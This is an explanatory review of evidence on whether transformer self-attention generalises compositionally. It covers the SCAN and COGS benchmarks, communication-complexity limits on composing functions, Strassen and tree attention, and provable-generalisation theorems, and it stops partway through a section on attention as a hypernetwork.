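# Whether self-attention lets transformers generalise compositionally: the evidence from synthetic benchmarks

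## Compositional generalisation, self-attention and how the tests are built

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat" the first time they hear it. In machine learning, the term means correctly handling combinations that were absent from the training data, when each part was present. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether neural networks can have this ability. The argument now centres on the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Its central operation is self-attention, which processes each word of an input using information from the other words.

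Compositional generalisation goes back to the linguistic principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that this principle alone excludes very little. A system could treat every sentence as one indivisible part, store a meaning for each, and still satisfy it. A usable test therefore has to specify the parts and rules, and evaluate the system on combinations held out of training.

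### Kinds of new combination

Systematicity is the ability to combine known parts in new ways at familiar lengths and depths, such as understanding "brown cat" after seeing "brown" and "cat" only in other phrases. Productivity is the ability to handle longer or more deeply nested combinations than any in training. A network trained on sentences no deeper than "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" would show productivity by interpreting "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Hupkes and colleagues test the two properties separately. They note that productivity is more controversial than systematicity as a claim about people, because nobody can prove that a natural language contains infinitely many sentences.

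Another distinction is between lexical and structural generalisation. Lexical generalisation is the use of a known word in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training and then appears as an object in the test. Structural generalisation is the use of a known phrase structure in a new position. For instance, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, and then one appears as a subject. Kim and Linzen (2020) made this distinction for their benchmark, *COGS*, and also count deeper nesting as structural. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalisation in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. The correct output has the same shape as many training outputs, with a different word in one slot. In structural cases, the training outputs don't provide a template that fits.

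### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. Their argument starts from the observation that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Learning from a phrase book would leave gaps in this ability, because a person can memorise any page without the rest.

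The "classical" explanation is that sentences and thoughts have constituents. The thoughts that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John contain the same parts and follow the same rules, so whoever can think one can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with a network in which one node stands for each whole proposition. Such a network can have a node for "a stands in relation R to b" without having one for "b stands in relation R to a", so a mind built this way would commonly be able to think one thought but not the other. They relied on systematicity rather than their argument from productivity because it led to the same conclusion without assuming that human capacities are unbounded, which connectionists could deny.

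They granted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a general-purpose computer, and so can run any symbolic program. They also granted that a designer could add the second node whenever the first is present. But they objected that "It's not enough just to stipulate systematicity" and that the theory must supply a mechanism that guarantees it. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, arguing that purely associative learning does not ensure systematic behaviour by design, though some network might still behave systematically. *Systematicity redux* turns the challenge into a dilemma in which a connectionist either fails to explain systematicity, or explains it by building a symbol system out of units and so offers no rival theory.

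Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also rule out networks that implement symbolic programs, which everyone agrees can compose. He traced the error to the assumption that each concept has its own node. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, so the pattern for "John" can differ depending on whether John loves or is loved, and later processing can use the difference. Chalmers added that this makes compositional meaning possible but does not guarantee it. His reply therefore refutes the claim that such networks cannot compose, but does not meet the demand for a guarantee.

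A more fundamental reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Aizawa, Matthews and Hadley, is that symbolic architectures don't guarantee systematicity either, because a programmer can write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". If that is right, architecture alone can't explain systematicity, and the explanation has to include the particular rules or training. Hadley also defined "strong" systematicity, a standard that later benchmarks took up. It requires a network to handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" never appeared as a subject in training.

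### Inside a transformer layer

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer takes in these vectors and returns an updated one for each token.

Inside the layer, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three new ones. The query determines which other tokens are relevant to this one. The key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is the content that a token passes on. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of Q, K and V gives the attention formula:

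Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing these scores by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key, keeps them from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for that token, so that the token's attention weights are positive and sum to 1. The token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by its attention weights.

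In the three-token sequence "jump left twice", the token "twice" might have the query (1, 2, 0, 1). Keys have four entries, so √dₖ is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump | (1, 1, 3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| left | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| twice | (2, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

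The output for "twice" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (0, 0), or about (6.7, 2.4). The vector now contains a good deal of "jump" and some "left".

If "run" replaces "jump" and has the same key but the value (4, 4), the weights stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the output changes to about (2.7, 5.1). The token "twice" attends to the same place but receives different content, which is roughly what a rule that applies to any verb requires. But the example works only because the two verbs share a key. The formula doesn't ensure that a rarely seen verb has a key like those of other verbs. Training has to do that, which makes this a concrete case of Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about guarantees.

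A layer runs several such computations, called self-attention heads, in parallel. As *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) explains, each head has its own learned matrices for queries, keys and values, so one head can pick out verbs while another picks out modifiers. The layer combines the heads' outputs, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result for each token separately.

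The formula ignores word order, so on its own it would give each word exactly the same output vector in "John loves Mary" as in "Mary loves John". Transformers therefore need position encodings. An absolute encoding adds to each token a vector for its place in the sequence, while a relative encoding brings the distance between two tokens into the computation. *Position-aware Self-attention with Relative Positional Encodings for Slot Filling* (2018) gives a reason to use relative encodings: "not" negates a verb shortly to its right, wherever the pair appears in the text. A network with absolute encodings has to compute such distances from the tokens' positions.

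Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, found that relative encodings raised translation scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 1.3 points for English to German and 0.3 for English to French. Adding absolute encodings did not improve the scores further. The choice between relative and absolute encodings matters for productivity because a learned vector for position 40 gets no training if every training input stops at 30 tokens.

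A transformer's depth is its number of layers. The second layer attends over vectors that already mix information from several tokens, so it can build on what the first layer combined. In "jump left twice", one layer could join "jump" with "left" and the next could apply "twice" to the pair. Deeper nesting requires more of these steps in sequence, and an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers to perform them.

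### Why the tests use artificial languages

It is hard to list every combination in a web-scale training set, so a correct answer from a model trained on one may reflect either composition or a close precedent in the data. With an artificial language, experimenters write the grammar and generate the sentences, so they know exactly which combinations the training data contains. Kim and Linzen generated their data from rules for this reason, and also to make sure that rare constructions occurred.

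Hupkes and colleagues add that results on natural data are hard to interpret, because a failure may come from data with too little signal for a model to learn composition, and a success may come from memorisation and heuristics. Controlled tests reduce this ambiguity but are less like real use. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, note that the largest models keep getting more competent, while small transformers trained on small diagnostic datasets still fail on new structures. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the architecture and the particular small dataset used, and the dataset may account for a large part of the score.

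### SCAN: a verb seen only on its own

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands, each paired with the one action sequence that carries it out. A small grammar produces the commands from 13 words, and the outputs use six actions. "Jump left" maps to LTURN JUMP. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever they modify, and "and" and "after" join two commands. The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

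In the best-known split, the training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, but it contains the other verbs both alone and in every kind of longer command, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test set consists of the longer commands with "jump". Someone who has learned that "run" means RUN, that "run twice" means RUN RUN and that "jump" means JUMP should answer JUMP JUMP to "jump twice". The researchers repeated the lone "jump" until it made up about a tenth of training presentations, so failures were not due to a lack of practice with the word.

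| Split | Held-out commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Longer commands with "turn left", seen alone in training | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Longer commands with "jump", seen alone in training | 1.2% |

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" is the most informative result in the table. The action LTURN appeared in the outputs of many other training commands, such as "walk left", so the network had direct evidence of how it behaves in context, whereas JUMP appeared only as the output for "jump". The network's internal vectors fit this explanation. "Run" was close to "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 (1 means the same direction), but the training command nearest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

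Adding a few longer "jump" commands to training raised accuracy to 38.3% with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A system that had extracted the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples of a new verb. Lake and Baroni conceded, though, that the original split may be too hard to learn from, because nothing in it shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Loula, Baroni and Lake responded in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) with splits in which networks have already seen every word in longer commands and only the arrangement is new, as in "jump around right". Networks did much better on these splits but still handled some new arrangements badly.

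All of these networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. Some had an attention mechanism, but none was a transformer. SCAN's first results therefore framed the question without testing self-attention.

### COGS: new places for words and phrases

Kim and Linzen did test transformers. In COGS the network translates an English sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

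`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks "the" rather than "a". The agent is the one who acts, and the theme is the thing acted on.

In the lexical case, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject. The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", for which the correct answer is `*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`. Training contains many sentences with the same structure but other nouns as the object.

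In the structural case, phrases with a modifier appear in training only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test includes "The cake on the table burned", whose logical form is `*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`, where "nmod.on" means that the cake is on the table. The noun nearest to "burned" is "table", but the cake burned. A network that had learned to link each verb to the closest noun on its left could do well in training but would get this sentence wrong.

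The training set had 24,155 examples, and the generalisation set had 1,000 examples of each of 21 cases. Kim and Linzen trained small transformers from scratch, with two layers to read the sentence, two to write the output, and four attention heads. An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly. The transformers reached 96% on new sentences of familiar kinds but averaged 35% on the generalisation set, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Recurrent networks did no better. Accuracy on the structural cases was zero or close to it, so almost all the correct answers were on lexical cases.

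In the lexical cases, Kim and Linzen normally gave one training example of each word to be generalised. Raising that to 100 improved accuracy markedly. Making the transformer five times larger did not help.

The zero scores on deeper nesting partly reflect a failure to produce long outputs. Training covered nesting up to depth 2 and testing began at depth 3, so the test outputs were also longer. In 90.3% of all errors on these cases, the networks stopped writing too early. Transformers struggled with long outputs even on familiar kinds of sentences. They scored 13% on ordinary test items whose answers exceeded 95 tokens, while one type of recurrent network scored 68%.

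Wu and colleagues, in *ReCOGS* (2023), found that three incidental details of the logical forms also strongly affect scores, and concluded that COGS partly measures skill with its notation. Researchers also dispute whether a structural case is fair when training never shows the phrase in the tested role. Later changes to position encodings and other design choices raised scores well above 35%. Kim and Linzen concluded that high accuracy would need a stronger structural bias than transformers have. Their experiment supports that conclusion for the models they trained, but it cannot separate the effect of the architecture from those of the dataset, the notation and the training settings.

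### Direct and step-by-step output

Networks trained on SCAN and COGS are direct models, meaning that their training examples give only the final answer for each input, without intermediate results. A step-by-step model learns to write each intermediate result before the final answer. For example, given the command "reverse repeat A B", in the style of the string-editing task that Hupkes and colleagues built, a direct model must produce B A B A at once. A step-by-step model first writes A B A B, the result of "repeat", and then reverses it.

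A direct model has to carry out both operations inside its layers, and no one checks the intermediate result. A step-by-step model writes that result out, and it becomes part of the input for the next operation. Each step therefore resembles a short problem from training, and the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. Errors in the written steps can still affect later ones.

Hupkes and colleagues built a related comparison, which they call a test of localism. They record a network's output for a whole expression, then force the same network to process the smaller parts first and check whether the answers agree. For example, the network should give the same answer for 14 − (2 + 3) as for 14 − 5. Different answers indicate that the network does not work out the parts first. They also cite Saxton and colleagues, who found that transformers answering mathematical questions coped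 fairly well with larger numbers and more numbers but did worse when a question required intermediate values. A model that answers directly may therefore fail because it has too few steps of computation, even if it has learned each operation.

### Representing, finding and extending a solution

Asking whether transformers can compose raises three questions, each needing different evidence. The first is whether any setting of a transformer's weights implements a compositional solution. Researchers can answer this without training a model, either with a proof or by building a network by hand. Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about Turing machines settles the question for networks in general, but not for a transformer with a given number of layers.

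Experiments are needed to show whether training finds such a solution. Hupkes and colleagues describe a study by Liška and colleagues, who trained many recurrent networks to apply memorised lookup tables one after another. The networks differed only in their starting weights, and a very small fraction of them composed the tables correctly. The architecture could evidently represent the solution, but training usually didn't find it.

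Neither looking inside a network nor finding high accuracy settles whether its solution holds on new combinations. Moisio and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, treat compositional representations as necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour. Lake and Baroni's main network scored 90.0% on the "turn left" split and answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly, yet it failed on "jump right and turn left".

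## Proofs about what attention layers can and cannot compose

The main proofs of what attention layers cannot do concern function composition, which means feeding the output of one function into another. To answer "What is the profession of John's mother?", a model has to find that John's mother is Helen and then that Helen is a doctor. If g maps people to their mothers and f maps people to their professions, the answer is f(g(John)).

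### Two functions in one layer

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions, f and g, once they have enough entries. The prompt lists every value of g and f, followed by a query x, and the layer must produce f(g(x)) at the query's token.

The proof models the layer as a communication game. Faye holds the function f, Grace holds g, and Xavier has to work out f(g(x)). All three may know x. Faye and Grace can send bits to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only needs to send g(x). Faye doesn't know that value, so her message has to let Xavier work out f(g(x)) for every value g(x) might take.

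If f has n possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are nⁿ candidates for f, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. With n = 4 there are 256 candidates, or 8 bits. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages, so she must send the same message for at least two candidates. Those two differ on some input, and if g(x) is that input, Xavier can't tell which answer is right.

An attention layer gives Faye a short message. A head's output is one sum over all tokens (exponentiated scores times values) divided by another (exponentiated scores alone). Faye can add up her own tokens' share of each sum and send only the totals. The top total is a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the head's output, and the bottom total is a single number. With H heads and p bits per number, she sends H(d + 1)p bits. A layer that always composed correctly would therefore let Xavier win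 with that many bits, which is impossible whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

When the functions are random, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least R / (3n log₂ n), where R is the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p. For example, a layer with 8 heads of width 64 and 16-bit numbers lets Faye send 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits.

| Domain size n | Bits needed for f | Shortfall R | Guaranteed error rate |
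|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,608 | none | none |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 1,920 | 6.25% |
| 4,096 | 49,152 | 40,832 | 27.7% |

The theorem's lower bound on the error rate stays below one third however large n becomes. For a layer with 96 heads of width 128, the theorem applies only to functions with more than about 14,000 entries. It also assumes that f has no pattern. If everyone in the prompt is a doctor, for example, Faye needs very few bits to describe f.

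Peng and colleagues point out that g hardly matters in the proof, since the bits in Grace's message are not counted. The same argument covers a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. The difficulty is that a layer computes a token's query vector before the token receives information from other tokens in that layer, so the query cannot match "Helen" unless an earlier layer has supplied the name.

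The theorem therefore limits how much information one layer can move between tokens. SCAN poses a different problem. The functions in this proof change with every prompt, but "twice" always means the same thing in SCAN, so a network can store the rule in its weights. A network could have enough capacity for SCAN and still fail to apply "twice" to a new verb.

### More layers, or more written steps

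A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first can bring g(x) to the query token and the second can use it to look up f. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, asked what happens with longer chains. In their task, each function takes the previous result together with a piece of the query:

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_(L−1)).

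They studied decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. They proved that L layers cannot compute this chain of L functions when

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. But L + 1 layers can do it, with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n.

The proof uses a prompt in which the function that the model must apply last comes first and is by far the longest. Its tokens cannot attend to the query, so they cannot identify the entry that will matter. Chen and colleagues treat each layer as one round of messages and show that, after every round, many different versions of the remaining functions would have produced exactly the same messages. After L rounds, the final token has received the same information in cases that need different answers.

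This was the first such proof for several layers that did not depend on an unproven conjecture, but for models of realistic size it covers only prompts far longer than any used in practice. With 8 heads of width 64 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 8,192, so the inequality covers a one-layer model only for prompts of at least 8,192¹⁶ tokens, or more than 10⁶². For two layers, the exponent rises from 16 to 256. The theorem shows that one extra layer can make a very large difference as prompts grow without limit, but it gives no reason to expect a particular model to fail on a particular chain.

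The limit also comes partly from one-way attention. In an encoder, where tokens attend in both directions, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough, because the layers can merge neighbouring functions in pairs, so eight functions become four, then two, then one.

Peng and colleagues also give an argument that covers any fixed number of layers. A computer can simulate such a transformer using memory that grows only as the logarithm of the prompt length. Most complexity theorists believe this is too little memory for some problems, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. If that belief is correct, no transformer of fixed depth solves those problems for all prompt lengths. The argument applies only to chains longer than about the logarithm of the prompt length, and it does not cover models that repeat their layers more often on longer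 inputs.

All of these bounds apply to models that answer directly, without writing intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues show that a single layer can compute their chain if the model writes out L intermediate results. Peng and colleagues prove that on long chains, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n / Hdp). Their proof uses chains whose length grows at the same rate, so the theory mostly confirms that step-by-step models need the steps, and a model that writes one step per function already meets the requirement.

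### Strassen attention

A standard attention score compares two tokens, but the question about John's mother involves three: the query, the fact about John and the fact about Helen. In *Strassen Attention*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) proved a new limit on standard attention and designed an operation that overcomes it.

The argument with Faye's message needs limited numerical precision, because a number with unlimited digits could hold the whole of f. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, removed this requirement with a technique that the later paper turned into a general method. The method splits the input positions into two groups and builds a table. Each row is one way to fill the first group, each column is one way to fill the second, and each cell holds the correct yes-or-no answer. The task's splitting VC dimension is the size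 of the largest set of rows on which the columns produce every possible pattern of answers, using the split that makes this set largest.

Looking up an entry in a list is a simple example. The first group contains a position, the second a list, and the answer is yes if the list has a 1 at that position. With lists of three entries, the rows are positions 1, 2 and 3. The list (1, 2, 1) gives yes, no, yes, and other lists give the other seven patterns, so the dimension is at least 3. For lists of n entries, it is at least n.

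A small attention layer cannot produce that much variety. Each head combines a few totals from one group with a few from the other, and a formula with few numbers and few operations can generate only a limited range of patterns, however precise the numbers are. Kozachinskiy and colleagues conclude that the number of heads, the width or the size of the output network must grow at least as fast as some power of the dimension. Function composition contains the lookup problem, with g supplying the position and f the list, so the limit also applies to composition. The power is unspecified, so the result gives no threshold like the 8,320 bits above.

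Strassen attention gives each token three vectors, here called a, b and c, and scores pairs of other tokens. For token i and the pair (j, k), the score is

(aᵢ·bⱼ + bⱼ·cₖ + cₖ·aᵢ) / √d.

Softmax turns the scores of all pairs into weights. The output for token i is the weighted sum of vⱼ ⊙ uₖ, where v and u are two kinds of value vector and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry.

Suppose the prompt contains four facts (John's mother is Helen, Charlotte's mother is Eve, Helen is a doctor, and Eve is a teacher) and the query is John. A designer can choose the vectors so that aᵢ·bⱼ is large when the first fact in a pair is about the person in the query, bⱼ·cₖ is large when the mother in the first fact is the person in the second, and cₖ·aᵢ is always zero. If each match adds 5 to the scaled score, the pairs that join a mother fact to a profession fact compare as follows.

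| First fact | Second fact | Score | Weight among these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's mother is Helen | Helen is a doctor | 10 | 98.7% |
| John's mother is Helen | Eve is a teacher | 5 | 0.7% |
| Charlotte's mother is Eve | Eve is a teacher | 5 | 0.7% |
| Charlotte's mother is Eve | Helen is a doctor | 0 | under 0.1% |

If every vⱼ consists of ones and uₖ encodes the profession, the output is very close to "doctor", so one layer has followed both links at once.

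Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one layer of Strassen attention, of constant size, can solve three other tasks that a small standard layer cannot. In Match3, the model has to find three numbers that add to zero modulo a given number, such as 3, 5 and 12 modulo 20. In the second task, it has to compose binary relations, in which one person can have many links, as in "Does any friend of Ana work with Ben?" The third is a variant of the relation task that triangular attention, an earlier three-way mechanism, cannot solve either. Kozachinskiy and colleagues consider relations a better test than functions because two standard layers can compose functions, but they conjecture that no fixed number of standard layers can compose relations. They also trained one-layer models on all four tasks, and Strassen attention clearly outperformed standard attention on each, so training did find useful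 weights.

Strassen attention is slower than standard attention, which takes a number of operations proportional to n² for n tokens. Strassen attention takes about n^2.37 with the best known method for multiplying matrices, and that method is too complicated for practical use. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) showed in *Poly-attention* that composing functions doesn't require the third comparison, cₖ·aᵢ. Without it, a program can first sum over k for each j and then sum over j for each i, and each stage takes only n² operations. They call the general form tree-attention, and one layer of it can chain any fixed number of functions.

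| Attention mechanism | Two functions in one layer | Three functions in one layer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | n² |
| Third-order (scores all triples directly) | Yes | No | n³ |
| Strassen | Yes | No | n^2.37 |
| Tree-attention | Yes | Yes | n² |

### RefEx: one head that combines attributes

Many compositional tasks require comparing only two tokens at a time. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, built one called RefEx. The model receives a command such as "red cylinder" and a six-by-six grid of objects, and must pick the cell containing the object described. Their smallest network has one attention layer with one head and no feed-forward network.

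In one test, the target is a red circle, which never appears in training. In another, it is a green square, which appears in training grids but never as the target. The one-head network reached 100% on both. It also reached 100% on a harder version with size words, where what counts as "small" depends on the other objects in the grid.

Sikarwar and colleagues then worked out how the trained network does this. Each object enters as a vector with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The network adds up the entries of each cell's output vector, which gives cell i the total

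Lᵢ = 2 + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ.

The 2 comes from the object's own two entries, which the layer passes through unchanged. Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from cell i to token j, and sⱼ is a fixed amount that token j contributes. The cell with the highest total is selected.

The researchers arranged the query-key scores in a matrix, with a row for each kind of object and a column for each command word. The learned values were high where the word names an attribute of the object and low elsewhere. The researchers then wrote a cleaner version of the matrix by hand, and the model scored 100% on every test with it.

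For example, consider a grid of four objects and the command "red cylinder". Suppose a match scores 2 and everything else scores 0, and each command word contributes s = 20 while each object contributes 0. For the red cylinder, both words match, so each word receives a weight proportional to e² ≈ 7.39, and each of the four objects receives a weight proportional to 1. The words' share of the attention is therefore 14.78 / 18.78, or 0.787.

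| Object | Score with "red" | Score with "cylinder" | Attention on the two words | Total L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 2 | 2 | 0.787 | 17.7 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 2 | 0.677 | 15.5 |
| Red circle | 2 | 0 | 0.677 | 15.5 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 8.7 |

A final softmax gives the red cylinder a probability of about 82%. The objects add nothing to the totals, but they affect the result in this example because they take some of the attention weight. If the two words were the only tokens attended to, their weights would always add up to 1 and all four objects would tie.

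The calculation works even if the model has never seen a red cylinder, because red circles are enough to train the score for "red" and blue cylinders are enough for "cylinder". This is a clear case of self-attention producing systematicity, but it depends heavily on the input format. Colour and shape have separate entries in the input, whereas the networks trained on SCAN had to learn that "jump" is the same sort of word as "run". Sikarwar and colleagues note that natural images don't come with their attributes separated.

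The training data also mattered. At first the network failed to generalise to green squares, though it handled red circles. The researchers suspected it had learned that green squares are never the answer. They removed about 75% of the green squares from the training grids, and accuracy rose to 100%. The architecture could represent the solution all along, but the network learned it only after the data changed.

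The model needed two layers to follow commands that relate one object to another, such as one asking for the object with the same colour as the small circle. On one test of such commands, accuracy was 31.9% with one layer and 99.4% with two. That fits the lower bounds, since the model has to identify the small circle before it can look for a matching colour.

### When generalisation is guaranteed

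The RefEx matrix shows that a generalising solution exists. A stronger theorem would show that every solution that fits the training data also generalises. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) proves such theorems for simplified transformers and some networks without attention.

They count a model as generalising compositionally if it makes no errors on any sequence whose tokens each take a value seen at that position in training. Length generalisation, their version of productivity, requires zero error at every length. Their simplest transformer computes

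output at position i = ω( (1/i) Σⱼ ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ),

where ψ handles a pair of tokens, the sum runs over positions up to i, and ω is a single invertible layer. Every pair gets the same weight 1/i, so the formula excludes softmax attention.

The guarantee requires that the correct function has this form, that the training data is unlimited, and that training covers every possible pair of tokens at every pair of positions. Training need not cover every longer combination. For three positions that each hold 0 or 1, the sequences 000, 011, 101 and 110 contain every pair, although they are only four of the eight possible sequences.

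Because ω is invertible, a model that gives the correct outputs in training must also compute the correct sum, up to a linear transformation. Ahuja and Mansouri use the way this sum changes with each token to show that the model's ψ must also match the true ψ up to a linear transformation. The outputs for new and longer sequences depend on sums of the same pair terms, so the model gets them right too.

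SCAN's "jump" split doesn't meet the condition on pairs, because "jump" never appears next to "twice" or any other word in the training set. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that split, and the networks' failure there doesn't contradict it.

The guarantee also fails if ω and ψ can be arbitrary functions. Such a model could compute the correct function on all the training data and the correct function plus a constant everywhere else, with no training error. Ahuja and Mansouri stress that this proves only that a bad solution exists, not that gradient descent would reach it. Real transformers have softmax and far more capacity than these theorems allow, so whether they generalise depends on which solutions training tends to find.

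*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) describes an idealised transformer that handles inputs of any length, with attention that depends on the tokens themselves, on nearby positions or on positions that repeat at regular intervals. In this transformer, the second half of an input of length 2N can obtain only about log N bits from the first half. If a task needs more, the solutions found by the framework's learning procedure must grow with the input, for example in depth, number of heads or precision. In experiments, transformers also had trouble generalising to longer inputs on such tasks.

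### A necessary and sufficient condition

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proposed a condition for compositional generalisation that covers any network built from components, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The components must connect in the same way as the steps of the task, which Li calls structural alignment. Each component's internal values must also correspond one to one with the true intermediate values on the training data. If two true values share an internal value, the network has lost information. If one true value has several internal values, a later component may receive one in the test that it never received in that context during training.

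In Li's example, the task is to compute y = (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Training includes all eight inputs except 100 and 110. The held-out input 100 combines two steps that appeared only separately in training. The first step takes the pair (1, 0), which appeared in 101, and gives 1. The second step therefore also takes (1, 0), which appeared in 010.

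A network with one component per step, trained with noise and a penalty that discourage redundant internal values, got both held-out inputs right in all 25 runs. An ordinary fully connected network got both wrong every time. The two-step network also got both wrong every time when Li left out the noise and penalty, or removed 001 and 011 from training. In the last case, this is because the correct answer equals x₂ on all four remaining examples, so a network that copies x₂ has no training error but gets both held-out inputs wrong.

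Li also describes how attention can help by reducing the number of distinct inputs that a component must have received in training. Attention adds weighted values, and the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. All six orders of three weighted values therefore give the same output, and training needs to include only one of them. Attention also tends to concentrate on a few tokens, which reduces the number of distinct inputs further. Unseen inputs become less likely but remain possible. Position encodings undo some of the benefit, because they make the same word produce different vectors in different places.

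The necessity half of Li's theorem assumes that a network can provably generalise only if its components received all their test inputs during training, or if some equivalent constraint holds. Given that assumption, this half follows almost directly from the definitions. The sufficiency half doesn't need the assumption, but someone must still know the structure of the task and build it into the network. That structure is known for an artificial grammar but much harder to supply for ordinary language, and a standard transformer would have to learn it.

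### Whether training finds the solution

Proofs about training are rarer and cover narrower cases. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, proved that gradient descent can recover every parameter of certain "teacher" models, and that the trained network also does well on many inputs unlike its training data. Their one-layer transformer uses attention weights that depend only on position, so it could not match "red" to red objects wherever they appear. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that training succeeds for a deep transformer on a task that needs the depth. That network uses cross-attention and learns from data that includes easier versions of the task.

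Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, combined theory with experiments on small transformers. The task mixes variable assignment with modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. If a stands for 4, for example, then a + 5 modulo 7 is 2. The networks generalised to combinations of variables and numbers not seen in training. They used the same feed-forward module for the addition whether a number appeared directly or through a variable. They learned addition first, then the mechanism for handling variables, and only began to solve some of the hard sequences held out of training in a final phase.

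## Experiments on attention heads as selectors of reusable operations

In *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism by which self-attention could compose known operations, and looked for it in small transformers trained from scratch. In their account, each head in a layer holds one fixed operation, and the attention scores across the heads set how much of each operation the layer applies to a given pair of tokens.

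Schug and colleagues showed that multi-head attention has the form of a hypernetwork, a network that sets the weights of another network. A hypernetwork takes in a short list of numbers, the latent code, and outputs the weights of a "value network", which processes the data. Different codes give different value networks. If a hypernetwork has learned codes for several operations, it might handle a new combination by mixing or rearranging them.

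### From heads to a hypernetwork

A layer combines its heads' weighted averages by multiplying them by an output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one slice per head gives

output at q = Σₕ Oₕ ( Σₖ aₕ Vₕ xₖ ).

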